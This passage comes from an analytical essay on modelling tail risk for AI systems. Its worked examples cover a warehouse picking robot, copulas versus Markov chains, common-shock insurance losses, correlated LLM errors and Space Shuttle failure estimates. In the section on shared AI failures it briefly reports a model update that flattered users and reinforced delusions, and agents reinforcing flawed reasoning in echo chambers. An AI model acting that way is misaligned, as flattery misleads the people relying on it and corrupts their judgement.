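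Even if the threshold is known, the estimate is imprecise. A thousand runs produce about 20 extreme delays. If the estimate is 2, its standard error is about 2/√20, or 0.45. The usual 95% interval, which *Adjusted Empirical Likelihood Method for the Tail Index of A Heavy-Tailed Distribution* (2019) also describes, is

2 × (1 ± 1.96/√20), or 1.1 to 2.9.

The 99.9% ES is 87 minutes at the upper end of this interval and about 2,600 at the lower end, a factor of 30. VaR varies only fivefold, from 57 to 288 minutes. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) reports the same pattern as typical of heavy-tailed distributions. With so few failures, the interval is a rough approximation. An exact calculation for a pure Pareto tail gives an interval of 1.2 to 3.0 and an ES of 83 to about 1,300 minutes, which is hardly more useful. To reduce the standard error to 0.1, the firm would need 400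 failures, or about 20,000 runs. Even then, the ES could lie between about 144 and 236 minutes.

Cohen (2017), in *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks*, derives a limit on how far into the tail such estimates can go. With N observations from a Pareto distribution, a modeller can't generally claim to estimate ES for tail probabilities below c/N, where c is a constant Cohen doesn't specify. N counts only the observations above the threshold, which here are the 20 failures. The worst 0.1% of all picks are the worst 5% of failures, so the firm would be estimating the average of a group from which it expects to have seen one member. The 99.99% ES, which a cautious insurer might well ask for, covers delays that the firm would expect to see only once in every 10,000 picks.

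If the estimate of a is too low, the firm spends too much on backup, but if it is too high, the firm underestimates its worst delays. Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation*, therefore multiply the Hill estimate by a factor below 1 to make overestimates rarer. With 20 failures from a pure Pareto tail, the plain estimate is too high 53% of the time, but only 8% of the time when multiplied by 0.7. That factor lowers an estimate of 2 to 1.4 and raises the 99.9% ES from 179 minutes to 595. This is a large increase, but the 179-minute figure is about as likely to be too low as too high.

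### Sampling error, the wrong family and missing failures

Collecting more records from the source will reduce the sampling error. But the tail estimate can also be wrong because the modeller chose the wrong family of distributions, or because the source never had one of the failures that the AI system will have. More records help only partly with the wrong family and not at all with the missing failure.

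Suppose the extreme delays still start at 20 minutes and average 40, as with a = 2, but the time beyond 20 minutes follows an exponential distribution, which has a much lighter tail than the power law. The 99.9% VaR falls only from 89 minutes to 80, but the ES falls from 179 to 100. The gap between the two cumulative curves never exceeds 0.16. By the approximation used earlier for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the threshold for detecting a gap doesn't fall to 0.16 until there are about 70 failures, which takes about 3,500 runs. With 20 failures, the firm could easily choose the wrong family of distributions and still pass the test.

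The Hill estimate doesn't show whether the data follow a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, point out that fitting a power law finds the best power law for the data even if the data don't follow one. They recommend testing the fit and then comparing it with alternatives such as the lognormal and exponential. They applied this method to 24 data sets that other researchers had conjectured to follow power laws, and the test ruled out a power law for some.

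Some tails follow a power law only at sizes that few samples reach. *Extreme value theory based confidence intervals* (2019) describes this problem for stable distributions, a family with power-law tails. When the true tail index is close to 2, the Hill estimator substantially overestimates it in samples of typical size, and an acceptable estimate may take a million observations or more. This error makes the tail look lighter than it is, which understates the risk of extreme events.

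A good match in the body of the distribution is even weaker evidence about the tail. *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (2013) gives the highest possible ES for a distribution when only its mean and standard deviation are known. For the worst 0.1% of cases, this maximum is √999 (about 31.6) standard deviations above the mean. Human picking times in Perrier's example have a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of about 4.5 minutes. Under the Gamma distribution, their 99.9% ES is 32 minutes, but another distribution with the same mean and standard deviation could have an ES as high as about 151 minutes.

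More data from the source narrow the choice of family, but only within the range the data cover. Gösgens and colleagues show why by taking any distribution, keeping it unchanged up to some very high level, and attaching a different tail beyond that. If the change affects only one run in a million, a record of 10,000 runs has at most a 1% chance of containing an affected run. Otherwise, the record is the same as it would have been without the change, so no method of analysis can detect it.

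A failure missing from the borrowed data is a different problem. Suppose mechanical pickers have extreme delays on 2% of runs with a = 3, and the firm has enough data to know both numbers exactly. The 99.9% ES is 81 minutes. The new robot has all the same delays, but on 0.05% of runs its vision system also confuses two products, and each mix-up takes a full eight-hour shift to fix. Half of the worst 0.1% of runs are now these 480-minute delays, and the other half are the longest mechanical delays, which average about 103 minutes. The ES therefore rises to about 291 minutes, while the VaR rises only from 54 to 68.

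No amount of data from the mechanical pickers could have corrected the estimate of 81. These pickers have no vision system, so their record is equally probable whether the probability of a vision failure, δ, is zero, 0.05% or 5%. By Bayes' rule, that record leaves beliefs about δ unchanged. More of the same data would only shrink the standard error around 81, which would make the wrong estimate look more certain.

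Methods for estimating the probability of unseen events also need data from the right process. At the National Academies workshop, the engineer Alon Orlitsky described the Good–Turing formula, which estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If the robot's first three failures in 500 runs all had different causes, the chance that the next run fails in yet another way is about 3/500, or 0.6%. When Orlitsky and his students used the formula to predict terrorist incidents in cities that had recently had few or none, the predictions tracked the actual numbers well. But applied to data from the mechanical pickers, the formula estimates only how often those pickers, not the robot, will fail in new ways. It also doesn't estimate how long a new kind of failure will last. Other participants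 objected that such methods ignore structure in the data and that analysts have to repeat the calculation as the system changes.

### Does a cap on losses solve the problem?

One reply is that real losses are never infinite. A warehouse can't lose more stock than it holds, and someone will eventually switch off a stuck robot. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) point out in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* that any loss with an upper bound has a finite mean, even when the data appear to come from a distribution with an infinite mean.

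Suppose a person takes over any order that the robot hasn't finished after eight hours, so no delay exceeds H = 480 minutes. The average excess beyond VaR is now the area under (v/x)^a from v to H, instead of from v to infinity:

ES = v + v/(a − 1) × [1 − (v/H)^(a − 1)].

With a = 1.5, v is 147 and the ES is 147 + 295 × (1 − 0.554), or 279 minutes. The next table compares this with the ES without a cap.

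| Tail index a | 99.9% ES without a cap | 99.9% ES with a cap at 480 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 179 | 162 |
| 1.5 | 442 | 279 |
| 1.2 | 1,457 | 397 |
| 1 | infinite | 473 |

The cap helps most where the uncertainty is greatest. The robot's first thousand runs gave an interval of 1.1 to 2.9 for a. Over that interval, the ES ranges from 86 to 430 minutes with the cap, a factor of five instead of 30 without it, so the firm's uncertainty about a affects the estimate much less.

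The modeller has to represent the cap correctly. When a person takes over after eight hours, every delay that would have lasted longer, such as one of 20 hours, ends at 480 minutes. If the modeller instead deletes all delays above 480 minutes and rescales the rest of the distribution, the ES at a = 1.2 is 279 rather than 397. Taleb and Cirillo discuss both approaches and prefer a smooth transformation, because the others create an abrupt change at the bound. That is reasonable for natural limits such as the size of a population, but a rule that ends delays at a fixed time does create an abrupt change.

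A cap is only as reliable as whatever enforces it. If nobody is available on a holiday weekend and delays can run to 4,800 minutes, the ES at a = 1.2 doubles to about 790. Chen and Wang warn that imposing bounds on a heavy-tailed model can give varying or even misleading results, and a bound chosen to make the ES look reasonable is the obvious example. Contracts also cap only what one party pays. An insurer that pays for at most eight hours of delay limits its own loss, not the loss of a customer who waits three days.

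Losses that are capped individually can still add up to more than the cap. Taleb and Cirillo note that a reinsurer can hold many capped contracts on the same source of risk, and each contract raises the most it can lose. Similarly, if the cap is 480 robot-minutes per robot and one bad update stops 50 robots, the total loss can reach 24,000 robot-minutes.

### Comparing options without knowing the tail

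Another reply is that the firm only needs to choose between options, and an error that affects both may not change the choice. Suppose two robots have the same vision system, but the first has extreme delays on 2% of picks and the second on 1%. If both have the same tail index a, halving the failure weight divides the ES by 2^(1/a). This factor is 1.26 at a = 3 and 1.78 at a = 1.2, and it is always above 1, so the second robot is better at every index.

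This ranking holds even when the ES is infinite. For such cases, Chen and Wang recommend stochastic dominance, which compares the two options' probabilities of exceeding each possible loss. If one option is never more likely than the other to exceed a given loss, it is at least as good under every measure that counts larger losses as worse.

However, the firm can't work out from a ranking how much the better robot is worth. The difference in ES between the two robots is 17 minutes at a = 3 and about 640 minutes at a = 1.2. If the better robot costs more, the firm still needs an estimate of a.

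The ranking can also be wrong if the two tails differ. Suppose the second robot fails half as often as the first, but its index is 1.5 and the first robot's is 2. The second robot is then less likely to exceed any delay between 20 and 80 minutes and more likely to exceed any longer delay. Its 99.9% ES is 278 minutes, compared with 179 for the first robot.

People and robots are unlikely to share the same tail, so an error in the robot's tail index a won't cancel out in that comparison. The conclusion is still robust here, because human pickers have a 99.9% ES of 32 minutes in Perrier's example, and the robot's is higher unless a exceeds about 8.6, far above any value in the table. This depends on the human tail being modelled correctly, and a Gamma distribution doesn't account for rare extreme events such as a picker collapsing in the aisle.

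### The sensitivity analysis a reviewer should demand

Perrier recommends sensitivity analysis, but his comparison varies the number of stages that use AI, from none to all, under one set of tail assumptions. A reviewer should also ask how the tail-risk estimate changes under different tail assumptions.

Suppose the firm will use the robot only if its 99.9% ES is below 300 minutes. The starting estimate has a failure weight of 2%, an index of 2 and delays that start at 20 minutes, which gives 179. The analyst first changes one assumption at a time:

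- Failure weight: at 0.5%, the rate from the older robotic pickers, the ES is 89. At 4%, it is 253.
- Source of the delays: a different record might put the shortest extreme delay at 30 minutes, which raises the ES to 268.
- Tail index: at a = 3 the ES is 81, and at a = 1.5 it is 442.

In these results, the tail index is the only assumption that changes the decision on its own. But a failure weight of 4% and delays that start at 30 minutes reverse the decision when combined, giving an ES of 379 even though the index is still 2. The analyst therefore has to vary the assumptions jointly as well as one at a time.

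The most useful result to report is the tail index at which the decision changes. For each combination of failure weight and source, the table gives the index at which the ES reaches 300 minutes. If the true index is lower, the firm should not use the robot.

| Failure weight | Delays start at 20 minutes | Delays start at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.30 | 1.44 |
| 2% | 1.67 | 1.92 |
| 4% | 1.89 | 2.18 |

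All six values lie inside the interval of 1.1 to 2.9 that the robot's first thousand runs would support, so the data can't settle the decision under any of these combinations. A report that gave only the 179 would have hidden this. The reviewer should also ask for a version that adds a failure found in none of the sources, such as the vision failure on 0.05% of runs, because none of the rows above allows for one.

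If the break-even index falls inside the plausible range, the firm can wait for more failures, but changing the robot's operation may be quicker. If a person takes over after eight hours, the break-even index falls from 1.67 to about 1.44, assuming a failure weight of 2% and delays starting at 20 minutes. If the person takes over after four hours, no delay can exceed 240 minutes, so the ES stays below 300 whatever the tail index, failure weight or source. The firm would then need to test whether someone takes over within four hours, which it can do in a week by stopping the robot on purpose.

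## Combining several stages and shared failures

Picking is one stage of an order. A forecaster predicts demand beforehand, a driver delivers the goods afterwards, and the firm wants the distribution of the total across all three stages. The modeller can't calculate this from the separate distributions without also assuming how the stages depend on each other. For example, if forecasting and picking each fail badly on 2% of runs, both fail on 0.04% of runs when the stages are independent, but on 2% when the same runs go wrong at both. Perrier models this dependence in two ways on the same imaginary warehouse, and they give opposite answers about whether an AI picker makes the worst outcomes worse.

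### One run with a copula

A copula joins distributions of continuous outcomes, such as times. By a theorem of the mathematician Abe Sklar, any joint distribution splits into the separate distributions and a copula C that links their percentiles:

F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂), F₃(x₃)).

The modeller can represent an AI picker by replacing F₂ and keeping C the same. If AI also alters how closely the stages depend on each other, the modeller can change C too.

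Perrier uses a Gaussian copula, which models dependence through correlated normal variables. He assumes a moderate correlation between forecast error and picking time, because badly wrong stock levels slow the pickers, and a weaker correlation between picking and delivery. He gives no values, so this run uses assumed correlations of 0.5 and 0.3.

1. Draw three independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, say 1.00, 0.35 and −0.78.
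2. Correlate them. The first stays at 1.00. The second becomes 0.5 × 1.00 + √(1 − 0.5²) × 0.35 = 0.80, and the third becomes 0.3 × 0.80 + √(1 − 0.3²) × (−0.78) = −0.50.
3. Convert each number to its percentile in the normal distribution. These are the 84th, 79th and 31st.
4. Look up each percentile in the distribution for its stage. Without AI, they give a forecast error of +15%, a picking time of 13.2 and a delivery time of 2.1.
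5. Add the three results, which gives 30.3.

If AI does the picking, only the second lookup changes, and the value at the 79th percentile becomes 10.3. Using the earlier 30-minute minimum for extreme delays, a run contains an extreme delay only if its picking percentile is above the 98th.

### One run with a Markov chain

A Markov chain suits a process that moves between a few states. It has a table of probabilities for the next state, which depend only on the current one. Perrier again gives no values, so these are invented:

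| Current state | Next: working | Next: minor failure | Next: major failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Minor failure | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Major failure | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The run starts in the working state and uses one random number between 0 and 1 per stage, say 0.42, 0.95 and 0.93. At forecasting, 0.42 is below 0.90, so the process keeps working. At picking, 0.95 falls between 0.90 and 0.99, so there is a minor failure. After a minor failure, the cut-offs drop to 0.60 and 0.90, so 0.93 produces a major failure at delivery. If the three states cost $10, $30 and $100 per stage, the run costs $140. In this chain, a failure at one stage makes failure at the next more likely, and a major failure at delivery is ten times as likely after a minor failure at picking as after a normal pick.

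Monte Carlo simulation repeats either procedure many times and ranks the totals, and the modeller reads VaR and ES off the ranking as before.

Perrier adds AI to the chain by making minor failures less likely and introducing a new, unlikely path to catastrophic failure. Suppose an AI picker lowers the 9% in the first row to 4% but raises the 1% to 3%. The chance of a major failure somewhere in the run then rises from 4.7% to 6.1%. If the AI picker leaves the 1% unchanged, the chance falls to 4.3%, so whether AI makes the process safer depends on a single invented probability.

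### Opposite answers from the same example

Perrier runs each model without AI, with AI for picking only (partial AI), and with AI at all three stages (full AI). The threshold in the fourth column is 30 for the copula model and 100 for the Markov model.

| Model | Use of AI | Mean | Chance of exceeding threshold | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 12.97 | 17% | 42.84 | 50.45 |
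| Copula | Partial | 10.86 | 11% | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| Copula | Full | 11.83 | 5% | 30.58 | 63.09 |
| Markov | None | 39.57 | 4% | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Markov | Partial | 40.36 | 6% | 127.64 | 165.64 |
| Markov | Full | 43.94 | 11% | 166.60 | 210.77 |

Partial AI lowers ES by 11% in the copula model and raises it by 28% in the Markov model. Neither model contains any data on AI failures, so the difference can only come from how Perrier set them up. He calls the scenarios hypothetical and presents the results as toy illustrations of the two methods, so it would be unfair to read them as a forecast. But his conclusion that AI "typically lowers mean outcomes but introduces heavier tails" fits only one of the four rows with AI, the copula model with full AI. The mean rises in the Markov model, and the tail measures improve in the copula model with partial AI.

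Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models of the same risk, partly because differences between their results show which structural assumptions matter most. They add that models with very different estimates can still be useful if they rank the options in the same order. Perrier's two models both rank full AI worst by ES, but they differ on partial AI, the option a warehouse would probably try first.

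### What drives the copula result

The copula model's total adds a signed forecast error, in percent, to a pick time and a delivery time. A forecast error of −30%, a pick time of 10 and a delivery time of 3 give a total of −17. At least one in five runs without AI has a total below zero. The forecast error also varies much more than the two times. If the stages are independent, it accounts for 225 of the total variance of about 248, or 91%.

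This largely explains why full AI has such a low VaR. With independent stages, the 95% VaR without AI is about 39. Reducing the standard deviation of the forecast error from 15 to 10, as Perrier assumes for the AI forecaster, and changing nothing else lowers the VaR to about 31.5. That drop of 7.5 is about 60% of the reported drop of 12.3, and the share is similar when forecasting and picking have a correlation of 0.5. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from an assumption about forecasting accuracy, and the forecast error is measured in a unit that doesn't belong in the sum.

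Partial AI does not change the forecaster. Its ES is lower because the AI's ordinary picks are two time units faster and more consistent, and perhaps because Perrier makes the AI picker less dependent on the forecast. The picking failures should have raised ES, but they hardly appear, as the earlier comparison of means showed.

In a normal distribution, the 95% ES is 1.254 times as far above the mean as the 95% VaR. Applying that ratio to the reported means and VaRs predicts an ES of 50.4 without AI and 44.6 with partial AI, close to the reported 50.45 and 44.82. So the total with partial AI behaves like a normal distribution, with no visible heavy tail. For full AI, the ratio predicts an ES of 35.3, far below the reported 63.09.

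The full-AI simulation must have included some large delays. If 2% of deliveries fail, its ordinary outcomes and forecasting failures should average about 10.28, so other failures added about 1.55 to the mean. Delivery failures averaging about 78 time units would explain this, as would a single delay of about 15,500 units in 10,000 runs, which a very heavy Pareto tail could produce by chance. Perrier doesn't report the number of runs or the failure parameters, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. Repeating the simulation with new random numbers would show whether the 63.09 figure is stable.

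Leaving out the forecast error and giving the failures a meaningful size reverses the result for partial AI. For picking times alone, with extreme delays that last at least 30 minutes and have a tail index of 2, replacing the human picker with AI lowers the 95% VaR from about 18 to 14 minutes but raises the 95% ES from about 21 to 33 minutes. The choice between a copula and a Markov chain is thus only part of the reason for the disagreement. Changing the total or the failure size within one method can produce just as much disagreement.

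To keep all three stages, a modeller should first convert the forecast error into a delay or a cost. Overstock and understock would need separate conversions, since both do harm and neither speeds up a delivery.

### Why the Gaussian copula misses joint extremes

The Gaussian copula also makes it too easy to assume that extreme failures won't coincide. Statisticians measure this with the coefficient of tail dependence,

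λ = the limit of Pr(U₂ > q | U₁ > q) as q approaches 1,

where U₁ and U₂ are the percentiles of two stages. In words, it is the chance that the second stage has an extreme outcome given that the first does, as "extreme" becomes stricter. For a Gaussian copula, λ is zero whenever the correlation is below 1.

This follows from how the simulated run was built. With a correlation of 0.5, the second normal number is half the first plus independent noise. An outcome that only one run in a thousand exceeds corresponds to a normal number of 3.09. If the first stage reaches that level, the second is centred on only 1.55, so the noise must add another 1.55 for the second stage to reach it too. At stricter levels the noise has to add more, which is increasingly unlikely.

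A t-copula adds one step. After correlating the normal numbers, the simulation draws a random number W from a chi-square distribution with ν degrees of freedom and multiplies all of them by √(ν/W). A small W moves every stage towards its extremes at once. With ν = 4 and W = 0.5, for example, the multiplier is 2.83. The values 1.00 and 0.80 from the earlier run become 2.83 and 2.26, and after conversion with the t-distribution they move from the worst 16% and 21% of outcomes to the worst 2.4% and 4.3%. The coefficient of tail dependence is now

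λ = 2 × T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where ρ is the correlation and T is the cumulative t-distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, λ is 25%. The table gives the chance that the second stage exceeds a level when the first stage does.

| Level exceeded by | Independent stages | Gaussian copula, ρ = 0.5 | t-copula, ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 20 | 5% | 24% | 34% |
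| 1 run in 100 | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The two copulas have the same correlation and the same single-stage distributions, but their probabilities of a double failure differ by a factor of 1.4 at the 1-in-20 level and about 5 at the 1-in-1,000 level. The firm could hardly observe the larger difference, because 10,000 runs would contain an average of 0.5 double failures at the 1-in-1,000 level under one copula and 2.6 under the other.

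Perrier lists the t-copula as an option but runs his example with the Gaussian one. Switching is easy, but the modeller then also needs evidence for ν. A low ν links extremes even when the correlation is zero (λ is still about 8% for ν = 4), and a very high ν makes the t-copula nearly Gaussian. The t-copula also treats both ends alike, so unusually fast picks and deliveries coincide as often as unusually slow ones. A modeller who expects only the failures to coincide could use a Gumbel copula, also on Perrier's list, which has tail dependence only at the upper end.

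Each additional stage makes the problem harder. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have 10 pairwise correlations and ten have 45. They report that most current AI risk models assume that parameters are independent, which is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

Assuming independence lowers the estimated risk. Suppose an attack needs three steps, and the analyst thinks each is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of success, depending on how capable the AI turns out to be. If the three uncertainties are independent, the average chance that the attack succeeds is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If one underlying capability decides all three, the average chance is the mean of 0.2³ and 0.6³, or 11.2%. However, Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling dependencies explicitly can introduce parameters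 so uncertain that they defeat the purpose, which is a good reason to keep the number of stages small.

### One cause, many policies

An insurer faces the same problem across customers, because a single faulty model update could cause claims from all of them. Xu and colleagues represent this with a common shock. Each policy i has a loss

Yᵢ = (1 − Z) × Yᵢ(ordinary) + Z × Yᵢ(shock),

where Z is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Every policy shares the same Z. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

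q(1 − q) × (μ(shock) − μ(ordinary))²,

where each μ is an expected loss. The luck of individual customers averages out, but the insurer still doesn't know whether the coming year will contain a shock.

Suppose the shock has a 1% chance each year, the expected loss per policy is $1,000 in an ordinary year, and it is $1 million in a shock year. The standard deviation of the average loss approaches

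√(0.01 × 0.99) × $999,000 ≈ $99,400.

For comparison, suppose each policy has an independent 1% chance of the $1 million loss. A single policy then has the same loss distribution as before, with an expected loss of $10,990. The table uses losses of exactly $1,000 or $1 million to isolate the effect of sharing.

| Number of policies | Standard deviation of average loss, separate shocks | Standard deviation of average loss, one common shock |
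|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99,400 | $99,400 |
| 100 | $9,940 | $99,400 |
| 10,000 | $994 | $99,400 |
| 1,000,000 | $99 | $99,400 |

A lookalike distribution fitted to individual losses would be the same in both columns. It could be perfectly accurate for each customer and still understate the uncertainty of a 10,000-policy portfolio by a factor of 100.

Higher premiums may not keep an insurer solvent after a shared shock. Xu and colleagues prove that if an insurer's assets per policy stay below the average shock loss by any fixed margin, its chance of insolvency is at least q in the limit as the portfolio grows. An insurer that held $50,000 per policy, more than four times the expected loss, would still fail in a shock year. The 95% VaR of the average loss is $1,000, which does not reflect this risk, while the 95% ES is $200,800. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need limits, exclusions,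 reinsurance or a public backstop for shared losses, however well they price each customer.

The formula assumes that a shock reaches every customer. If three AI providers with independent shocks each supply 27% of the customers, and the rest are spread across so many providers that their shocks average out, the standard deviation is about $46,000. With ten independent providers of equal size, it is about $31,400. Adding customers therefore reduces the risk only if they use other providers whose failures are independent.

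### How shared are AI failures?

The market is close to the first of those cases. Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and that three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking the agent economy uses. A flaw at one of these companies can affect many applications at once. Researchers found a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have exposed customer data. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. A single court ruling can also raise expected losses for many insured firms, even if no system's behaviour changes.

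Trout and colleagues also give reasons to expect less correlation. Providers run several model families with different weaknesses, most application developers keep a backup with another provider, and frequent updates remove old flaws quickly. Attacks that work on nearly all models have so far only been demonstrated and have not caused a major loss. But backups protect mainly against outages. If a model confidently misreads a label, nothing triggers a switch to the backup, and the backup might misread the label too.

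*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether different models make the same mistakes. On one collection of multiple-choice tests, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that erred at random would choose the same one a third of the time when both were wrong. Actual agreement was substantially higher, reaching 97% for two related models from Meta. Models agreed more on their errors if they shared a developer or an architecture, and also if they were more accurate. If that pattern continues, a firm that picks the two most accurate models will get less protection from the second than it expects.

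*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results for legal questions. When models failed on a question, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote may have done worse partly because weak models outvoted strong ones, but that doesn't explain why all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. Even if each model were wrong half the time, 15 independent models would all be wrong on only about one question in 33,000. Some of these questions may be very hard or have a wrong official answer, but for an insurer, a question too hard for every model is still a shared failure.

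The insurer needs to know how often two models fail together and whether they fail in the same way. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure that combines the two. Each model answers a question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers for two models. Among the pairs in which at least one model is wrong, the measure is the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose the right answer is A, one model answers B, B, B, C, A, and the other answers B, B, A, A, A. Six pairs match on B and three have both models right, so the measure is 6/(25 − 3), or 27%. A warehouse could use it to compare two vision systems on the same set of difficult labels.

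The evidence is mixed. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested whether questions tend to go right or wrong together, as they should if they depend on the same missing knowledge. Within one model, independently drawn answers showed no such structure, but it appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or a set of worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. The structure that remained after correcting for this was marginal.

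The other studies look at whether models fail on the same question, while Ali looks at whether one model's failures on different questions are linked, so his results don't contradict theirs. His results are a reason not to attribute every pattern in test scores to shared gaps in knowledge. They also suggest that configuration can create shared errors, which matters for a vendor that gives thousands of customers the same prompt.

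Test errors are only indirect evidence about losses. Agents can also influence each other while they work. Trout and colleagues describe how agents on social networks built for them have created echo chambers that reinforced flawed reasoning. They add that these episodes have so far been short-lived and have not caused catastrophic losses.

### Adding shared failures to a borrowed record

Most of the warehouse's sources would make failures look nearly independent. Grippers wear out one at a time, and one picker's mistake seldom causes another's. A flu outbreak or a power cut can affect them all, but these events are usually easy to recognise and model separately. Records of cloud outages and faulty software updates are better sources for shared failures, though poor ones for the robot's individual error rate.

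Reliability engineers often combine the two kinds of evidence with a beta factor, β, which is the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause common to all units. If each robot fails on a fraction p of runs, the chance that a robot and its backup fail on the same run is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p at 2%, the chance that a stage and its backup both fail is 0.04% if β is zero, 0.14% if β is 5%, and 0.23% if β is 10%. Even a small shared component makes joint failure several times more likely than it would be if the two failed independently.

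The firm can learn something about β before any disaster happens by running the main vision system and the backup on the same 10,000 test picks, including damaged labels and new packaging. If each system is wrong on 200 picks and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 4 of the same picks. If the firm counts 40, the implied β is about 19%. This estimate covers only errors that the test picks can trigger, so the firm also needs a separate shock in the model for events such as a bad update that reaches both systems overnight. Neither the test nor the pickers' record can supply the probability of that shock, so the firm should recalculate ES with several values for it.

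## How stand-ins have fared once outcomes were known

Nobody will know for years whether the warehouse's estimate of the worst delays was accurate. Rocket engineers and banks borrowed records long before anyone did so for AI, and some of their estimates can now be compared with what happened. The Space Shuttle is the most useful case because the programme is over and every flight is on record.

### The Space Shuttle's boosters

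Challenger broke up after launch in January 1986, on the Shuttle's 25th flight. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official accident report, compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew. They ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

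Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had looked for a record to borrow. Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the Shuttle off the pad, so he counted failures among earlier solid-fuel rockets and found 121 in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman describes three adjustments to that rate:

1. Leave out the first few flights of each design, when engineers were still finding their mistakes. This might lower the rate to 1 in 50.
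2. Allow for the special care that NASA could take in choosing and inspecting parts. The rate might then fall below 1 in 100, though 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.
3. Double the result, because the Shuttle had two boosters. The chance of losing a Shuttle to a booster becomes 1 in 25 without special care, or about 1 in 50 with it.

NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew. This was a fair reason to adjust the rockets' record, but the officials didn't offer a better record to use instead. They argued that because people flew on the Shuttle, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

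NASA's *Space Shuttle Era Facts* (2012) lists the number of flights for each orbiter, and these add up to 135. Each flight used two boosters, and one of the 270 failed catastrophically when a seal on Challenger let hot gas escape. The table compares that outcome with several failure rates.

| Failure rate per booster | Expected failures among 270 boosters | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 5.4 | 2% |
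| 1 in 100 | 2.7 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27 | 21% |
| 1 in 200,000 (management's figure, if boosters were the only danger) | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The borrowed rate came much closer to the outcome than management's did, but it was probably too high without the allowance for special care. A single failure shows very little beyond that, because the 95% interval for the chance of losing a Shuttle to a booster runs from about 1 in 5,300 flights to 1 in 25. The rate of 1 in 1,000, which Feynman thought unattainable, fits the outcome slightly better than 1 in 100 does.

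Even this comparison makes the test look stronger than it was, because Feynman chose which estimate to highlight after Challenger failed. Only the 110 later flights could test that estimate against outcomes he didn't already know. None of their boosters failed. The chance of that was 11% if each booster had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and 1% if each had a 1 in 50 chance. But NASA had redesigned the joint that leaked, so those flights used a different booster from the one the estimate described.

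The second loss began when a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank during launch and broke the heat protection on the left wing, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Hot air entered the wing during re-entry and melted its structure. The boosters played no part, so no record of solid-fuel rockets, however long, could have supplied a rate for this failure.

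Someone who applied the 1-in-50 booster estimate to the whole Shuttle would have expected 2.7 losses in 135 flights. There were two, so the estimate would have looked accurate, even though one of those losses was a kind of accident missing from the source data.

### Cold days and borrowed rubber

An average rate can also hide the conditions that make a failure likely. Each joint in Challenger's boosters had two rubber O-rings to contain hot gas, and engineers had found erosion on rings from earlier flights. To predict its depth, they used a formula suggested by data on a similar material, in which erosion grew as the 0.58 power of the heat. They then adjusted other numbers until the model matched the observed erosion, about a third of the ring's radius.

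This formula, a lookalike inside the larger one, failed because it left out a mechanism. It predicted how much rubber would burn away, but gas could also blow past a ring that had barely eroded. Its erosion predictions were also imprecise, with measurements ranging from half to twice the predicted value. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut one full radius deep, officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that something was wrong.

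The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, written after the accident, accepted 1 in 50 as the long-run failure rate of a mature solid-fuel motor. It recommended splitting that record by type of failure and asking how the Shuttle's design differed. For example, the Shuttle's joint resembled one on the Titan III rocket, but its second ring suggested a lower chance of failure and the shape of its insulation a higher one.

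The same appendix used erosion data from 23 earlier flights to estimate the risk at 31°F, the joint temperature engineers had predicted for Challenger's launch. A statistical model gave each joint a 95% chance of erosion on the first ring. In the flight record, gas had blown past about 29% of eroded first rings, and about 29% of those cases also had erosion on the second ring. Multiplying the three figures gives each joint about an 8% chance of second-ring erosion. If the six joints are treated as independent at a given temperature, the chance that at least one second ring would erode is 39%.

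The appendix gave no probability for the last step, the failure of an eroded second ring, because no second ring had yet failed. If one in ten eroded second rings failed, the chance of losing the Shuttle would be about 1 in 21 at 31°F. At 70°F, where the same model gives each joint less than a 3% chance of erosion, the chance of a loss would be about 1 in 750.

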